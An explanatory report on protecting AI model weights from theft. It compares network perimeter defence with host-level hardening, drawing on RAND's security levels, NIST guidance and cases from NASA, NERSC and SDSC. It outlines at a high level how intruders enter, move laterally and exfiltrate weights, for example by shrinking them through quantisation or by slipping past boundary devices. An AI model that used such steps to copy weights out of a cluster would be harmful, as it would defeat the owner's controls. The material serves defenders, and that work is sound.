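# Host-level hardening and network perimeter defence for securing AI model weights

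## Model weights, research clusters and the two models of defence

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A large language model has hundreds of billions or trillions of them. The weights and a fairly short program that describes how to combine them make up the model, and anyone who has both can run it on suitable hardware. The companies with the most capable ("frontier") models generally keep their weights secret and sell access to the models' answers. Securing the weights means stopping anyone from copying them without permission.

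Model weights are hard to protect because they are useful only while somebody is using them. They sit on a research cluster, a group of connected machines with shared storage on which researchers run their own code. Often the same facility also serves paying customers. Security engineers have two broad ways of defending it. Host-level hardening configures each machine, or host, to resist attack even from other machines on its own network. Perimeter defence draws a boundary around the trusted network and filters, logs or blocks whatever crosses it. Nearly everyone uses some of both, but staff time and researchers' patience are limited, and the two approaches fail in different ways. Which matters more depends on who is attacking and how much traffic the cluster has to let in and out.

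### Why one copy is enough for a thief

Most later work on the subject starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, the American research organisation. RAND singled out the weights because they are the product of everything expensive about a model: the computing, the training data and the improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids these costs and needs only enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap compared with training it, and the architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is small and many engineers have to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

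A legitimate release suggests how quickly a file of weights can become a working service. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its model Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that seven providers were already selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. However, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, the model is far too large for an ordinary PC and needs a powerful server with several graphics processors. A thief would also lack the developer's help. Neither obstacle would delay a competent company for long, and a government would have even less trouble.

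Nobody can take back a leaked copy of a model's weights. RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) points out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training the developer put in before release, and that the developer no longer has any say in who uses the model or for what.

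The size of model weights helps the defender. A trillion numbers are too many to memorise, so a thief has to move a large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the techniques behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### How large the file is

The size of the file is the number of parameters (individual weights) multiplied by the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight to give bytes. For a model with a trillion parameters:

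- at 16 bits each, 10¹² × 16 ÷ 8 = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes
- at 8 bits each, 1 terabyte
- at 4 bits each, half a terabyte

Developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter counts, so the real examples come from open ones. In October, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the release of a model exactly the size of this example. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly in a 4-bit format. The formula gives 1.4 terabytes, and Willison put the published files at 1.56 terabytes. The files average about 4.5 bits per parameter because 4-bit formats need some shared scaling factors and parts of the model keep a higher precision. At 16 bits per parameter, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes.

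The precision of the weights matters for security as well as for storage. RAND reasonably assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. But an intruder who can run programs inside the cluster may be able to convert the weights from 16 bits to 4 before removing them, which would lose some quality but cut the amount of data to a quarter. The relevant size for defence is therefore that of the smallest version a thief would find worth having, not that of the file on disk.

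### Where the copies lie

A developer always has more than one copy of a model's weights. Long-term copies are kept in storage, often object storage, which holds data as self-contained units and supports little more than storing and retrieving them. When the model runs, its weights are also in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A large model's weights are split across many chips.

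Training adds checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that engineers save checkpoints often because hardware in a facility of this size fails daily, sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that has lasted weeks. A checkpoint from late in the run is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model.

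Some copies of the weights are unplanned. Thiergart said that, as of May 2025, weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though laboratories were likely to scale this back. Guo and Tomlinson write that if a cluster does not properly clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the chip's next user may be able to read what remains. Some customers also run a model on their own premises, which requires a full copy on machines the developer does not control.

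All this works against the defender, because a thief can choose the worst-protected copy. RAND treats exploiting extra, less secure copies as a separate method of attack. It considers gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems to be a precondition for many other controls.

### One job, four zones

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which NIST published in July 2026 as SP 800-239, divides an AI data centre into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. To follow a piece of work through these zones, suppose a researcher wants to train an existing model a little further on a new collection of medical questions.

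The researcher starts in the access zone, which connects the cluster to outside networks. A login machine there checks the researcher's identity and opens a command line. The medical questions arrive through a data transfer node, which moves large files between outside storage and the cluster's storage. The same zone usually holds the AI gateway, which receives customers' requests, passes them to the right servers and records the replies.

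The researcher submits the job from the command line to a scheduler in the management zone. The scheduler, such as the widely used Slurm, finds and reserves free machines. Administrators also use this zone to set up machines, manage accounts and collect logs. Ordinary researchers have no reason to log in to the management zone, but every job depends on it, and an intruder who took it over could reconfigure much of the rest of the cluster.

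The job then starts on hosts in the computing zone. The hosts load the researcher's code and standard libraries such as PyTorch, and fetch a checkpoint and the medical questions from the data storage zone. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack and the hosts across racks, since the machines have to exchange updates constantly. Every so often the job writes a new checkpoint to storage. When it ends, the researcher goes back through the access zone to look at the results.

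During this job, the weights have moved between storage and the accelerators, perhaps many times, without crossing the outer boundary. Only a login session, a dataset and some results have crossed it. This helps perimeter defence because a terabyte leaving the network would be unusual, but it also means that a filter at the boundary has no part in most of what happens to the weights.

Real clusters are more complicated than the four-zone layout. Guo and Tomlinson allow for an AI gateway inside the computing zone, and they describe training runs that span several data centres. Microsoft connects its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables for this purpose. Traffic in these runs travels between cities instead of staying within one building, so attackers can try to intercept it on the way.

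### The five steps of a theft

An outside thief has to complete five steps, a condensed version of what security specialists call the kill chain (the full sequence of actions in an attack).

1. **Enter.** The intruder gets a working login, or a running program, somewhere inside. A stolen password will do, as will a flaw in a service that faces the internet.
2. **Gain privileges.** The first foothold is usually an ordinary account with ordinary rights. The intruder looks for a way to become an administrator of that machine, for instance by breaking out of a container, the software compartment in which a job runs.
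3. **Move.** The first machine seldom holds the weights. Lateral movement is the intruder's progress from there to other machines, with stolen credentials or through systems that the machines share.
4. **Read the weights.** The intruder reaches an account or a program with permission to open the file, or a memory in which the weights lie unencrypted.
5. **Carry them out.** The data leaves over the network or on a portable drive. Until then the developer has had a break-in but has not lost the model.

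Some thefts take fewer steps. A researcher who works with the weights every day starts at the step of reading them, and someone who steals a laptop holding a copy skips the first three steps. RAND also lists attacks that don't access the weight file at all. In distillation, for example, an attacker trains an imitation on large numbers of the model's answers. This produces a different and usually weaker model, and it requires other defences.

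The two models of defence differ in the steps they try to stop.

| Step | Host-level hardening | Perimeter defence |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | Patches exposed services and demands strong proof of identity | Blocks uninvited connections and sends all logins through a few guarded gateways |
| Gain privileges | Confines programs and removes software the machine does not need | Does nothing on a machine that the intruder has already reached |
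| Move | Refuses unproven requests, including those from neighbouring machines | Helps only where there are further boundaries inside the network |
| Read the weights | Limits which accounts and programs can open the file | Can isolate the few systems that must read the weights (a weight enclave) |
| Carry them out | Helps little once the intruder administers the machine | Blocks unknown destinations, logs traffic and can cap its volume |

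Host-level hardening is most useful for the rows in the middle of the table, and perimeter defence for those at either end. In the last row, an intruder with full control of a host can switch off whatever that host was doing to prevent the weights from leaving, but a limit on a separate gateway stays in force until the intruder takes over the gateway too. A perimeter without internal boundaries gives no protection between entry and exit, where an intruder may spend weeks.

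Guo and Tomlinson lean towards host-level defence. They judge firewalls and virtual private networks often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and supply-chain attacks. They recommend zero trust, which means checking every request by user and device, even if it comes from inside the network. Their claim that zero trust keeps an attacker from stealing the model even after one component is compromised seems too strong, because if that component is the server that loads the weights, its requests will pass every check. Their draft also calls the AI gateway a critical chokepoint and suggests that high-security sites limit the rate at which data passes through their gateways, so it does not rely on zero trust alone.

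### Three kinds of openness

The more that has to cross a perimeter for work to continue, the less the perimeter can block. "Openness" means three different things here, and a cluster can have any one without the others.

Outside users, such as employees at home, researchers at a partner university or tenants who rent part of the machine, may log in to the cluster. The cluster is designed to let anyone with the right credentials run code inside the perimeter, which is also the first step of a theft. The perimeter can check who is connecting, but after that the hosts have to keep users apart. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust problem on rented infrastructure, in which the tenants want privacy for their data, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to guard against harmful code from the tenants.

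Attackers can get into a laboratory through the outside code and data it uses. Almost all AI research relies on software written by outsiders. In December 2022, attackers targeted PyTorch users with a malicious package named torchtriton, and in 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted harmful code in repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites from which AI developers routinely download. Datasets and ready-made models carry a similar risk. Blocking every outside login does not prevent these attacks, because the laboratory's own staff can let them in by installing compromised software.

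A company that sells access to a model has to let the model's outputs leave its network continuously. Each answer is small, but the total volume is large, and an intruder might hide stolen data in it. RAND reports heated disagreement among its experts about limiting the output rate of systems that can access the weights. Some thought the measure would be extremely useful and barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought it would fail and severely disrupt normal use.

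A commercial laboratory may bar outsiders from logging in but still send model outputs to millions of people. A university computing centre has many outside accounts and perhaps no public model. A site that only trains models can block both outside logins and outputs, but it will still need new software. These sites are vulnerable at different steps of a theft, so they need different mixtures of defences.

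### Who is attacking: RAND's scale

The 2024 RAND report also introduced the scale that people in this field now use to measure protection. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class describes a single operation and sets a rough upper limit on its resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the classes unchanged in 2026.

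| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack tools | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or (for insiders) real access but fewer means | SL3 |
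| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

OC3 covers both criminal gangs abroad and resentful members of the research team, though they have little in common and a firewall that stops the gang does nothing about the researcher. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, but it acknowledges that the measures only partly overlap. RAND believes that the top states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

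The experts also estimated how likely each class is to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. RAND assumes an ordinary technology company with ordinary security, and counts anything that brings the attacker closer to the weights as a success. Even an amateur has a 40 to 60 percent chance of tricking an employee or exploiting an unpatched flaw. OC3 has a 60 to 80 percent chance of finding and using a previously unknown flaw, and a better than 80 percent chance of widening its access once inside. OC4 has a better than 80 percent chance of exploiting a poorly protected extra copy. Reaching into a network with no outside connection is much harder, with a 20 to 40 percent chance of success for OC3 and OC4 and 60 to 80 percent for OC5. These figures are rounded expert opinions, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, a company with ordinary security should expect serious attackers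 to get in and widen their access, and has to stop them at a later stage.

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed against the class with the same number. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers (at SL2 and SL4, most of them), but RAND sets a weaker standard for SL5, which is that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations. RAND's sample measures for each level are cumulative and draw on both models of defence. SL2 keeps weights only on servers, not on personal devices. SL3 lets people work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output, as well as confidential computing, which processes data in protected memory that the machine's own operating system cannot read. SL5 moves weights that are not in production use to a completely isolated network. The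 number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND offered these lists as a starting point and explicitly not as a standard. In 2026, RAND published fuller controls for SL3, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) did the same for SL5. The experts of 2024 largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's own view was that nobody could reach SL5 at the time. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and working towards SL3, while a few were starting on parts of SL4 and some were much lower. This was a personal estimate, since laboratories do not publish their level.

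The people and budgets in the table also date from before AI did much of the attacker's work. Thiergart mentioned that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Guo and Tomlinson now expect AI to make such attacks faster to develop and cheaper to run. One person with $10,000 can probably do more today than under the 2024 definition of OC2, and a laboratory that built its defences only to meet SL2 has less margin than it did then.

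## Stopping intruders at the network boundary

A network perimeter usually consists of several devices in a row, each of which checks different information about an incoming connection. Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks with a header that gives the sender's address, the destination's address and a port number. The port number identifies the service the packet is for, such as remote login or web pages. Most of the work of running a perimeter is deciding which ports to open, on which machines and to whom.

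### The path of one login

Suppose a researcher at home logs in to the cluster with SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote logins, which normally uses port 22. The connection first reaches a router with a packet filter, a list of rules about addresses and ports. The rules might admit traffic for port 22 on the login machine and drop everything else. The router checks each packet's header against the list and keeps no record of it, so hardware can do this at the full speed of the line. The filter can't identify who is logging in, and the sender's address is weak evidence because an attacker can connect from a machine they have already taken over at a trusted university.

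A stateful firewall keeps a table of open connections, so it can admit the reply to a request that started inside and refuse a similar packet that nobody asked for. Some of these firewalls also read the commands of particular protocols. FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, sends its commands over one connection and its data over others, and a stateful firewall can read the commands and open a data port for just those two machines, unless the commands are encrypted. Draney, Campbell and Walter (2007), in *NERSC Cyber Security Challenges That Require DOE Development and Support*, described a trade-off with encryption at NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre in California. SSH kept attackers from capturing passwords sent over the network, but it also kept the monitoring systems at the border from inspecting what happened in a session. A firewall log can show that a researcher's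 laptop stayed connected for forty minutes and received 300 megabytes, but not whether the researcher was editing a script or looking for checkpoints.

The third stage checks the user's identity through either a virtual private network (VPN) or a login gateway. Both can require a password and a second proof, such as a code from a physical device. A VPN then typically gives the laptop an address on the internal network, so any malicious software on the laptop can reach that network too. A login gateway gives narrower access, since the connection ends on a guarded machine that passes on only a login session. Neither can distinguish the researcher from somebody who has stolen the researcher's credentials, or from an intruder who takes over the laptop after a successful login.

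Behind the gateway, a well-designed network has segments with more filters between them. A filter in front of the management segment can stop a training job from connecting to the administrators' machines. The filter in front of storage is less useful, because the job must be allowed to fetch a checkpoint, and the packets look the same whether the receiving program will train the model or copy it.

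### A strict perimeter that researchers could work with

In the mid-2000s, NASA's Ames Research Center in California had to protect Columbia, a new supercomputer with 10,240 processors, whose users worked in ways that made a perimeter difficult. Hinke, Kolano and Keller describe how it did so in *Addressing the Tension Between Strong Perimeter Control and Usability*. Most users worked elsewhere, at other NASA centres, companies and universities, and they ran programs that nobody had vetted. They also wanted to move files at up to 10 gigabits per second (Gb/s), often at night when no user was present.

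The designers placed Columbia, its mass storage and some related machines in an enclave and treated every user as an outsider, including those in the same building. Users log in through a secure front end, an inexpensive Linux server so stripped down that they can't create a directory on it. They enter a PIN and a number that changes every 30 seconds, shown on an electronic fob, and must also pass a password or cryptographic key check. The machine they want inside the enclave then requires its own login. A program on the user's own computer answers the key checks automatically, so users only have to deal with the fob.

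A script that transfers files unattended can't read a fob, so the user logs in to a key server with the fob beforehand and receives a temporary key that is valid for a period such as a week. The script presents the key to a second gateway, which accepts only file-transfer commands and rewrites them if necessary to comply with the security policy. The transfer can write only to directories the user has listed in advance, and never to security files such as the user's own keys. Someone who steals the temporary key can therefore write unwanted files to those directories until it expires, but can do little else.

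The fastest transfers posed a different problem because they needed many open ports. A program called bbFTP gains speed by opening many parallel connections, each on its own port, and software for sharing work between computing centres needed even more ports. Hinke and colleagues cite a test in which a range of about 3,000 open ports was too small for production use. Leaving thousands of ports permanently open would expose any service listening on one of them. NASA therefore had the transfer program request the ports it needed from a controller, which adds a rule for that host to the router's packet filter and removes it when the transfer ends. NASA used a router because the firewalls of the time could not inspect traffic at 10 Gb/s.

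Before building this system, the team visited six large computing centres and interviewed staff at a seventh. One approach was to rely only on the supercomputer's own login. Others were fixed lists of permitted sites, temporary blocks on addresses that scanned the machine, and a website where a successful login opened the router to the user's address. The strictest approach was a VPN, which NASA rejected because every user would have needed special software.

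Hinke and colleagues show that a strict perimeter can accommodate demanding users, but they give no figures on attacks before or after. Columbia's users had been vetted, so the design deals only with attacks by non-users. Connections that start inside the enclave may go almost anywhere, because the designers thought researchers' needs were too changeable to restrict. That was reasonable for unclassified science, but if the enclave held model weights, an intruder who got past the front end could send them to almost any address.

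### What the perimeter does well

The main advantage of defending the perimeter is that there are far fewer systems to maintain. NASA needed to enforce use of its fob on only two front-end servers, rather than on every system in the enclave. NERSC had over 8,700 processors in 2007 and was about to add a machine with 19,344 more. Draney and colleagues wrote that security updates across so many systems working in unison were often impossible without serious disruption. Large training runs have the same problem, because restarting hosts to patch them interrupts the run.

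Organisations are slow to patch their systems. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches by the American telecommunications company Verizon, looked at flaws that the US government lists as known to be in use by attackers. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of those they found on their systems, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days. Between 60 and 70 percent were still open a week after detection, a share that had hardly changed despite several years of effort. A firewall that blocks the vulnerable service protects the machine until the flaw is fixed.

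Some machines are never patched, and others are insecure by design. St Sauver (2008), in *Cyberinfrastructure Architectures, Security and Advanced Applications*, gave the example of internet telephones at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each phone contained a small web server for changing its settings, and all of them had the same administrator password, which was printed in the manual. MIT put the phones on a separate network segment and blocked web connections to it. St Sauver also cited data showing that attackers generally took over an unpatched Windows computer within ten minutes of its going online, less time than it took to download the patches. In research clusters, the equivalents of these phones are old storage controllers, power equipment and experimental hardware.

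A perimeter also lets administrators cut outside connections at a few routers while they investigate an intruder whose methods they don't yet understand. Disconnecting thousands of hosts individually takes longer, and the intruder may control some of them. An intruder who controls only a compute host also cannot access the logs kept at the boundary.

### How intruders get past it

The simplest way for an attacker to get through a firewall is to use a port that has to be open. According to AlgeriaTech (2026), the security company Mandiant found that the three most exploited flaws of 2025 were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint. All three are business applications that organisations make available over the internet, so a firewall that let users reach them would also have let the attackers through. According to DomainTools (2025), which summarises Verizon's previous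 report, 42 percent of exploited flaws affected web applications, while 22 percent affected VPNs and other boundary devices. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is the AI gateway. Guo and Tomlinson consider the access zone of an AI data centre more exposed than that of an ordinary supercomputer because of this gateway and because the centre exchanges datasets with outside systems.

An intruder can also trick someone inside into opening the connection. St Sauver described a common firewall policy that blocks unrequested traffic, permits everything outbound and admits the replies. If an employee visits a malicious web page, the page arrives as a permitted reply and its code runs behind the firewall. The compromised computer can then connect to the intruder's server and receive commands as replies.

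An intruder with stolen credentials can get through any gateway that accepts them. Draney and colleagues called credential theft one of the most common forms of attack on NERSC. In Verizon's data, credential abuse was the first step in 13 percent of breaches but played some part in 39 percent, more than any other method. A second factor makes a stolen password much less useful, but attackers have found ways around it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), Mandiant's summary of its 2025 investigations, describes groups that phone a company's help desk and persuade the staff to let them past the second factor. Eleven percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated began with some form of phone deception.

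A traditional perimeter gives administrators less reason to secure the machines behind it, which helps intruders once they are inside. St Sauver, who ran security programmes for the American research network Internet2, gave the example of a university of 20,000 people. If one in a thousand is dishonest, careless or easy to trick, there are 20 weak points inside the boundary. He thought organisations that wanted a firewall should place it as close as possible to the systems it protected, so that fewer people were on the trusted side. By the same reasoning, a weight enclave with its own gateway would be preferable to a strong perimeter around the whole company.

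A perimeter is convenient because it controls traffic for many machines in one place, but this also makes mistakes there more serious. One wrong line in a router's rules can expose every machine behind it or cut off every user, while a mistake on a single host usually affects only that host. St Sauver warned that people planning a perimeter sometimes forget IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. A filter that covers only the older addresses may leave the same machines reachable by the newer ones. He also noted that traffic between two institutions might pass through half a dozen firewalls, counting those of the department, the institution and the machine itself at each end. When a transfer fails, someone has to check all of them, and few users know who runs even their own. Administrators under pressure to fix these failures are likely to add exceptions that nobody later removes.

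### Flaws in the boundary devices themselves

Firewalls, routers and VPN gateways run complex software and have to accept packets from anyone on the internet, and attackers increasingly target them. In Verizon's 2025 data breach report, covered in SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, VPNs and other edge devices were the target in 22 percent of breaches that involved an exploited flaw, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Organisations had fully patched only about half of these edge-device flaws, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

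The 2026 edition measured something slightly different, the share of all breaches in which an attacker compromised a network device. That share rose from 1.5 percent to 5 percent. The 2025 edition originally gave 0.3 percent, but Verizon has since changed how it classifies attacks through remote-access equipment, which makes 1.5 percent the comparable figure. Exploited flaws of all kinds became the most common way in, at 31 percent of breaches, close to the 32 percent Mandiant found in its own cases.

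The five percent figure understates the danger to a laboratory with valuable weights, because criminals after money committed most of the breaches in Verizon's data. Kutscher describes espionage groups that deliberately target VPNs and routers, because these devices usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on servers and laptops. An intruder who controls a router can use its built-in diagnostic functions to record traffic and pick out any unencrypted passwords. BRICKSTORM, a malicious program that Mandiant found on such devices, survives reboots and has stayed undetected for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find the program they can no longer establish how the intruder got in.

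Faster patching would help only in part. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the manufacturer released a fix. Devices that will never get another fix have a clearer remedy, which is replacement. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns in *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that state attackers use unsupported firewalls, routers and VPN gateways to enter networks and stay in them. In an accompanying directive, CISA orders American civilian agencies to replace such equipment within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). The long deadline leaves known entry points in place and suggests that the agencies have a lot of this equipment.

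Well-funded companies have the same trouble. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's head of security, told a conference in 2026 that half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the past year were on perimeter devices. Eclypsium (2026), which reported the speech, sells protection for such devices, but the figure is the bank's own. Opet blamed the "opaque devices" that manufacturers supply. NASA's front end was better in this respect than many later products because it was an ordinary Linux server with very little on it, which its owners could inspect and monitor like any other host.

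### What a firewall costs open science

Universities and national laboratories have also objected to firewalls because they slow down large transfers. In 2007, NERSC received about 2 terabytes a day from the internet and sent out 0.4 terabytes, mostly in transfers of over 10 gigabytes each. When scientists complained of slow transfers, the staff often traced the problem to a commercial firewall or VPN server. Office firewalls are built to handle many small connections. A large scientific transfer sends packets in dense bursts, and the firewall drops some if they arrive faster than it can inspect them.

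Dropping even a few packets can slow a transfer that uses TCP, the protocol that numbers packets, resends lost ones and sets the transfer's speed. TCP carries more than 95 percent of the traffic on ESnet, the Department of Energy's research network, according to EPOC (2025), an American group that helps institutions move research data. The sender keeps a "window", a limit on how much data can be in transit at once. In TCP's classic version, Reno, the window grows by one segment (the data in one packet) per round trip and halves whenever a packet goes missing.

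The speed limit follows from this rule. Let the window reach *W* segments before each loss. It then drops to *W*/2 and needs *W*/2 round trips to recover, during which the sender transmits about 3*W*²/8 packets. If the network loses a fraction *p* of packets, there is one loss for every 1/*p* packets sent, so 3*W*²/8 = 1/*p*, and *W* is proportional to 1/√*p*. Since the sender transmits roughly one window per round trip,

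rate ≤ (segment size ÷ round-trip time) ÷ √*p*

The full derivation puts a factor of about 1.2 in front. Engineers usually leave it out, because it varies with how often the receiver acknowledges packets. For segments of 1,460 bytes, a round trip of 50 milliseconds (roughly that of a connection across much of the United States) and one packet lost in 22,000:

- 1,460 × 8 = 11,680 bits per segment
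- 11,680 ÷ 0.05 = 233,600 bits per second
- 233,600 × √22,000 ≈ 35 million bits per second, or 35 Mb/s

This transfer uses about a third of one percent of a 10 Gb/s line, so a terabyte takes 64 hours instead of 13 minutes. To fill the line, the network could lose no more than about one packet in 1.8 billion. The loss is easy to miss because the same formula gives 1.7 Gb/s over a local connection with a 1-millisecond round trip. ESnet (2014) taught engineers to recognise the symptoms with an example in which the network looks healthy and nearly idle, but a test shows one packet lost in 20,000 and transfers run at a tenth of the expected speed.

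Newer versions of TCP weaken this argument, though CUBIC, long the default in Linux, does so only slightly. How fast it recovers from a loss depends less on the round-trip time, but at this rate of loss the formula in its published standard gives only about 47 Mb/s, compared with 42 Mb/s for Reno if one keeps the factor of 1.2. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, makes a bigger difference. It estimates the capacity of the path from the timing of acknowledgements and doesn't treat a single lost packet as a sign of congestion, so one loss in 22,000 should barely affect it. EPOC still warns in its slides that high performance with packet loss is "essentially impossible" beyond metropolitan distances, but it relies on measurements of Reno and another older method, H-TCP, in what appears to be the same chart that ESnet was showing in 2014.

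Users can also get around the limit by splitting a transfer across parallel connections, as NASA users did with bbFTP. Sixteen connections at 35 Mb/s carry about 550 Mb/s in total, and thieves can use the same method. The remaining objection is that no version of TCP can send data through a firewall faster than the firewall can inspect it, and a firewall fast enough for a large research site is expensive.

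### The Science DMZ

ESnet responded by taking large transfers out of the firewall's path. *The Science DMZ* (Dart, Rotman and colleagues, 2013) presented this as a general design for data-intensive research. The name comes from the "demilitarised zone" of ordinary network security, a separate area at the edge of a network for services that outsiders need to reach. NSRC (2016), a group that trains network engineers, lists four parts of the design: a science network separate from the general-purpose one, machines used only for data transfer, regular performance tests, and a security policy written for this environment.

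A dataset from a partner university reaches the site's border router, where a packet filter checks that the address and port are on a short list. The dataset then goes to a data transfer node without passing through the firewall that protects the offices. A monitoring system checks a copy of the traffic for signs of attack. Because it works on a copy, it can't slow the transfer or drop packets. If it detects something suspicious, the staff can add a block to the router's list. ESnet (2019) also recommended keeping the number of devices on the path small, so that engineers can quickly find the one that is losing packets.

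NERSC had reached a similar arrangement by 2007. It placed its supercomputers on the outermost part of its network, where users could reach them at full speed, and used firewalls to protect the staff network and sensitive systems from the internet and the supercomputers. Draney and colleagues in effect treated their most expensive machines as likely to be compromised at some point. The San Diego Supercomputer Center went further and used no firewalls.

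The Science DMZ gives up some protection. A passive monitor can raise an alert only after the first hostile packets have arrived, and it can't inspect encrypted content any better than a firewall can. But the exposed machine is easier to defend than a general-purpose one. A data transfer node needs few accounts and no web browser or email. Because it offers only one or two services, a short packet filter can protect it nearly as well as a firewall would.

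An AI laboratory should be careful about copying the whole design, which was made for institutions whose work includes sending large files to outsiders quickly. A data transfer node has a fast route out and a connection to the cluster's storage, the two things a thief of weights most wants. Guo and Tomlinson therefore consider monitoring and logging essential on these nodes. Most laboratories need to bring in large datasets but seldom have a reason to send out a terabyte, so they can keep the fast path for incoming data, limit what leaves, and give the transfer nodes no access to the storage that holds the weights. The node still has to withstand whatever traffic the router's short list allows, so its configuration is as important as anything at the boundary.

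## Making each machine defend itself

Some organisations configure every machine as if it were a data transfer node that had to protect itself from attacks over the internet. *Life Without Firewalls* (Singer, 2003) describes how the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) did this with several thousand machines. The centre had no site firewall. It had about 6,000 users, only 300 of whom worked on site, and it trusted them no more than it trusted outsiders. The machines its staff managed had recently gone almost four years without an intrusion.

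About ten years earlier, intruders had returned to SDSC's machines as fast as staff could remove them, which *Security: Myths, Reality, Effectiveness* (Singer and Peisert, 2003) compares to whack-a-mole. The staff eventually shut down the entire network, reinstalled the machines and reconnected each one only when they considered it secure. The centre's Cray supercomputer was down for three weeks. The director never wanted to repeat this, so the new arrangements had to last, but they also had to leave researchers free to work as they liked.

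### What San Diego did

The staff built a "reference system" for each operating system they supported. They installed the manufacturer's version on one machine and removed unneeded software, especially programs that waited for network connections or that ran with administrator rights no matter who started them. They repeated this until the machine worked as they wanted, then wrote an automatic installer that could reproduce that setup, with all patches, on any number of machines.

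At every start and once a night, a program called cfengine compared each machine's files and permissions with the reference and restored whatever had changed. If an intruder replaced the login program during the day, cfengine would restore the original that night, keep a copy of the altered file and log the change. It also caught innocent lapses, such as a patch missed by a machine in storage. The reference was on a central partition that ordinary machines could read but not write to, so an intruder on a desktop couldn't alter it. An intruder with administrator rights on a machine could presumably still have switched cfengine off there, a weakness of any check that runs on the machine it is checking.

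Singer and Peisert describe having one person per operating system test and distribute patches. Each patch went first to a single machine, then, for Microsoft systems, to volunteers' desktops, and then to every machine that needed it. The staff gave priority to flaws that attackers could exploit remotely and to flaws with a known exploit.

Intruders at the time routinely recorded passwords sent over the network. SDSC banned any login method that sent a reusable secret unprotected between its trusted networks and others. It moved its users to SSH and to Kerberos, in which a central server issues temporary tickets in place of passwords. It turned off telnet, a remote-login program, in September 1998.

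Users who wanted administrator rights had to explain why and sign an agreement, which their supervisors also signed. Most then received access through sudo, a program that can restrict a user to certain administrator commands and logs each one. Very few people had the master ("root") password. Singer acknowledged that users could subvert sudo and that SDSC relied on its own rules to deter them. Every machine also sent its logs to a central host, out of reach of an intruder who had altered the local copies. By 2003 the centre had eight years of logs.

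SDSC did keep some boundaries. Its file server had network routes only to the trusted networks, which contained only managed machines. A packet from elsewhere might reach the server, but the server had no route for a reply, so an outsider couldn't hold a two-way connection. Researchers who wanted to run their own machines had to use a separate network called the Outback, and staff seized many compromised machines from it over the years. SDSC also filtered out packets with forged internal addresses and kept Windows machines on their own network. Singer thought most organisations spent more than 90 percent of their security effort on firewalls and should spend less than 5 percent. His own centre had in effect moved its perimeter from around the whole site to around the data, and a weight enclave follows the same idea.

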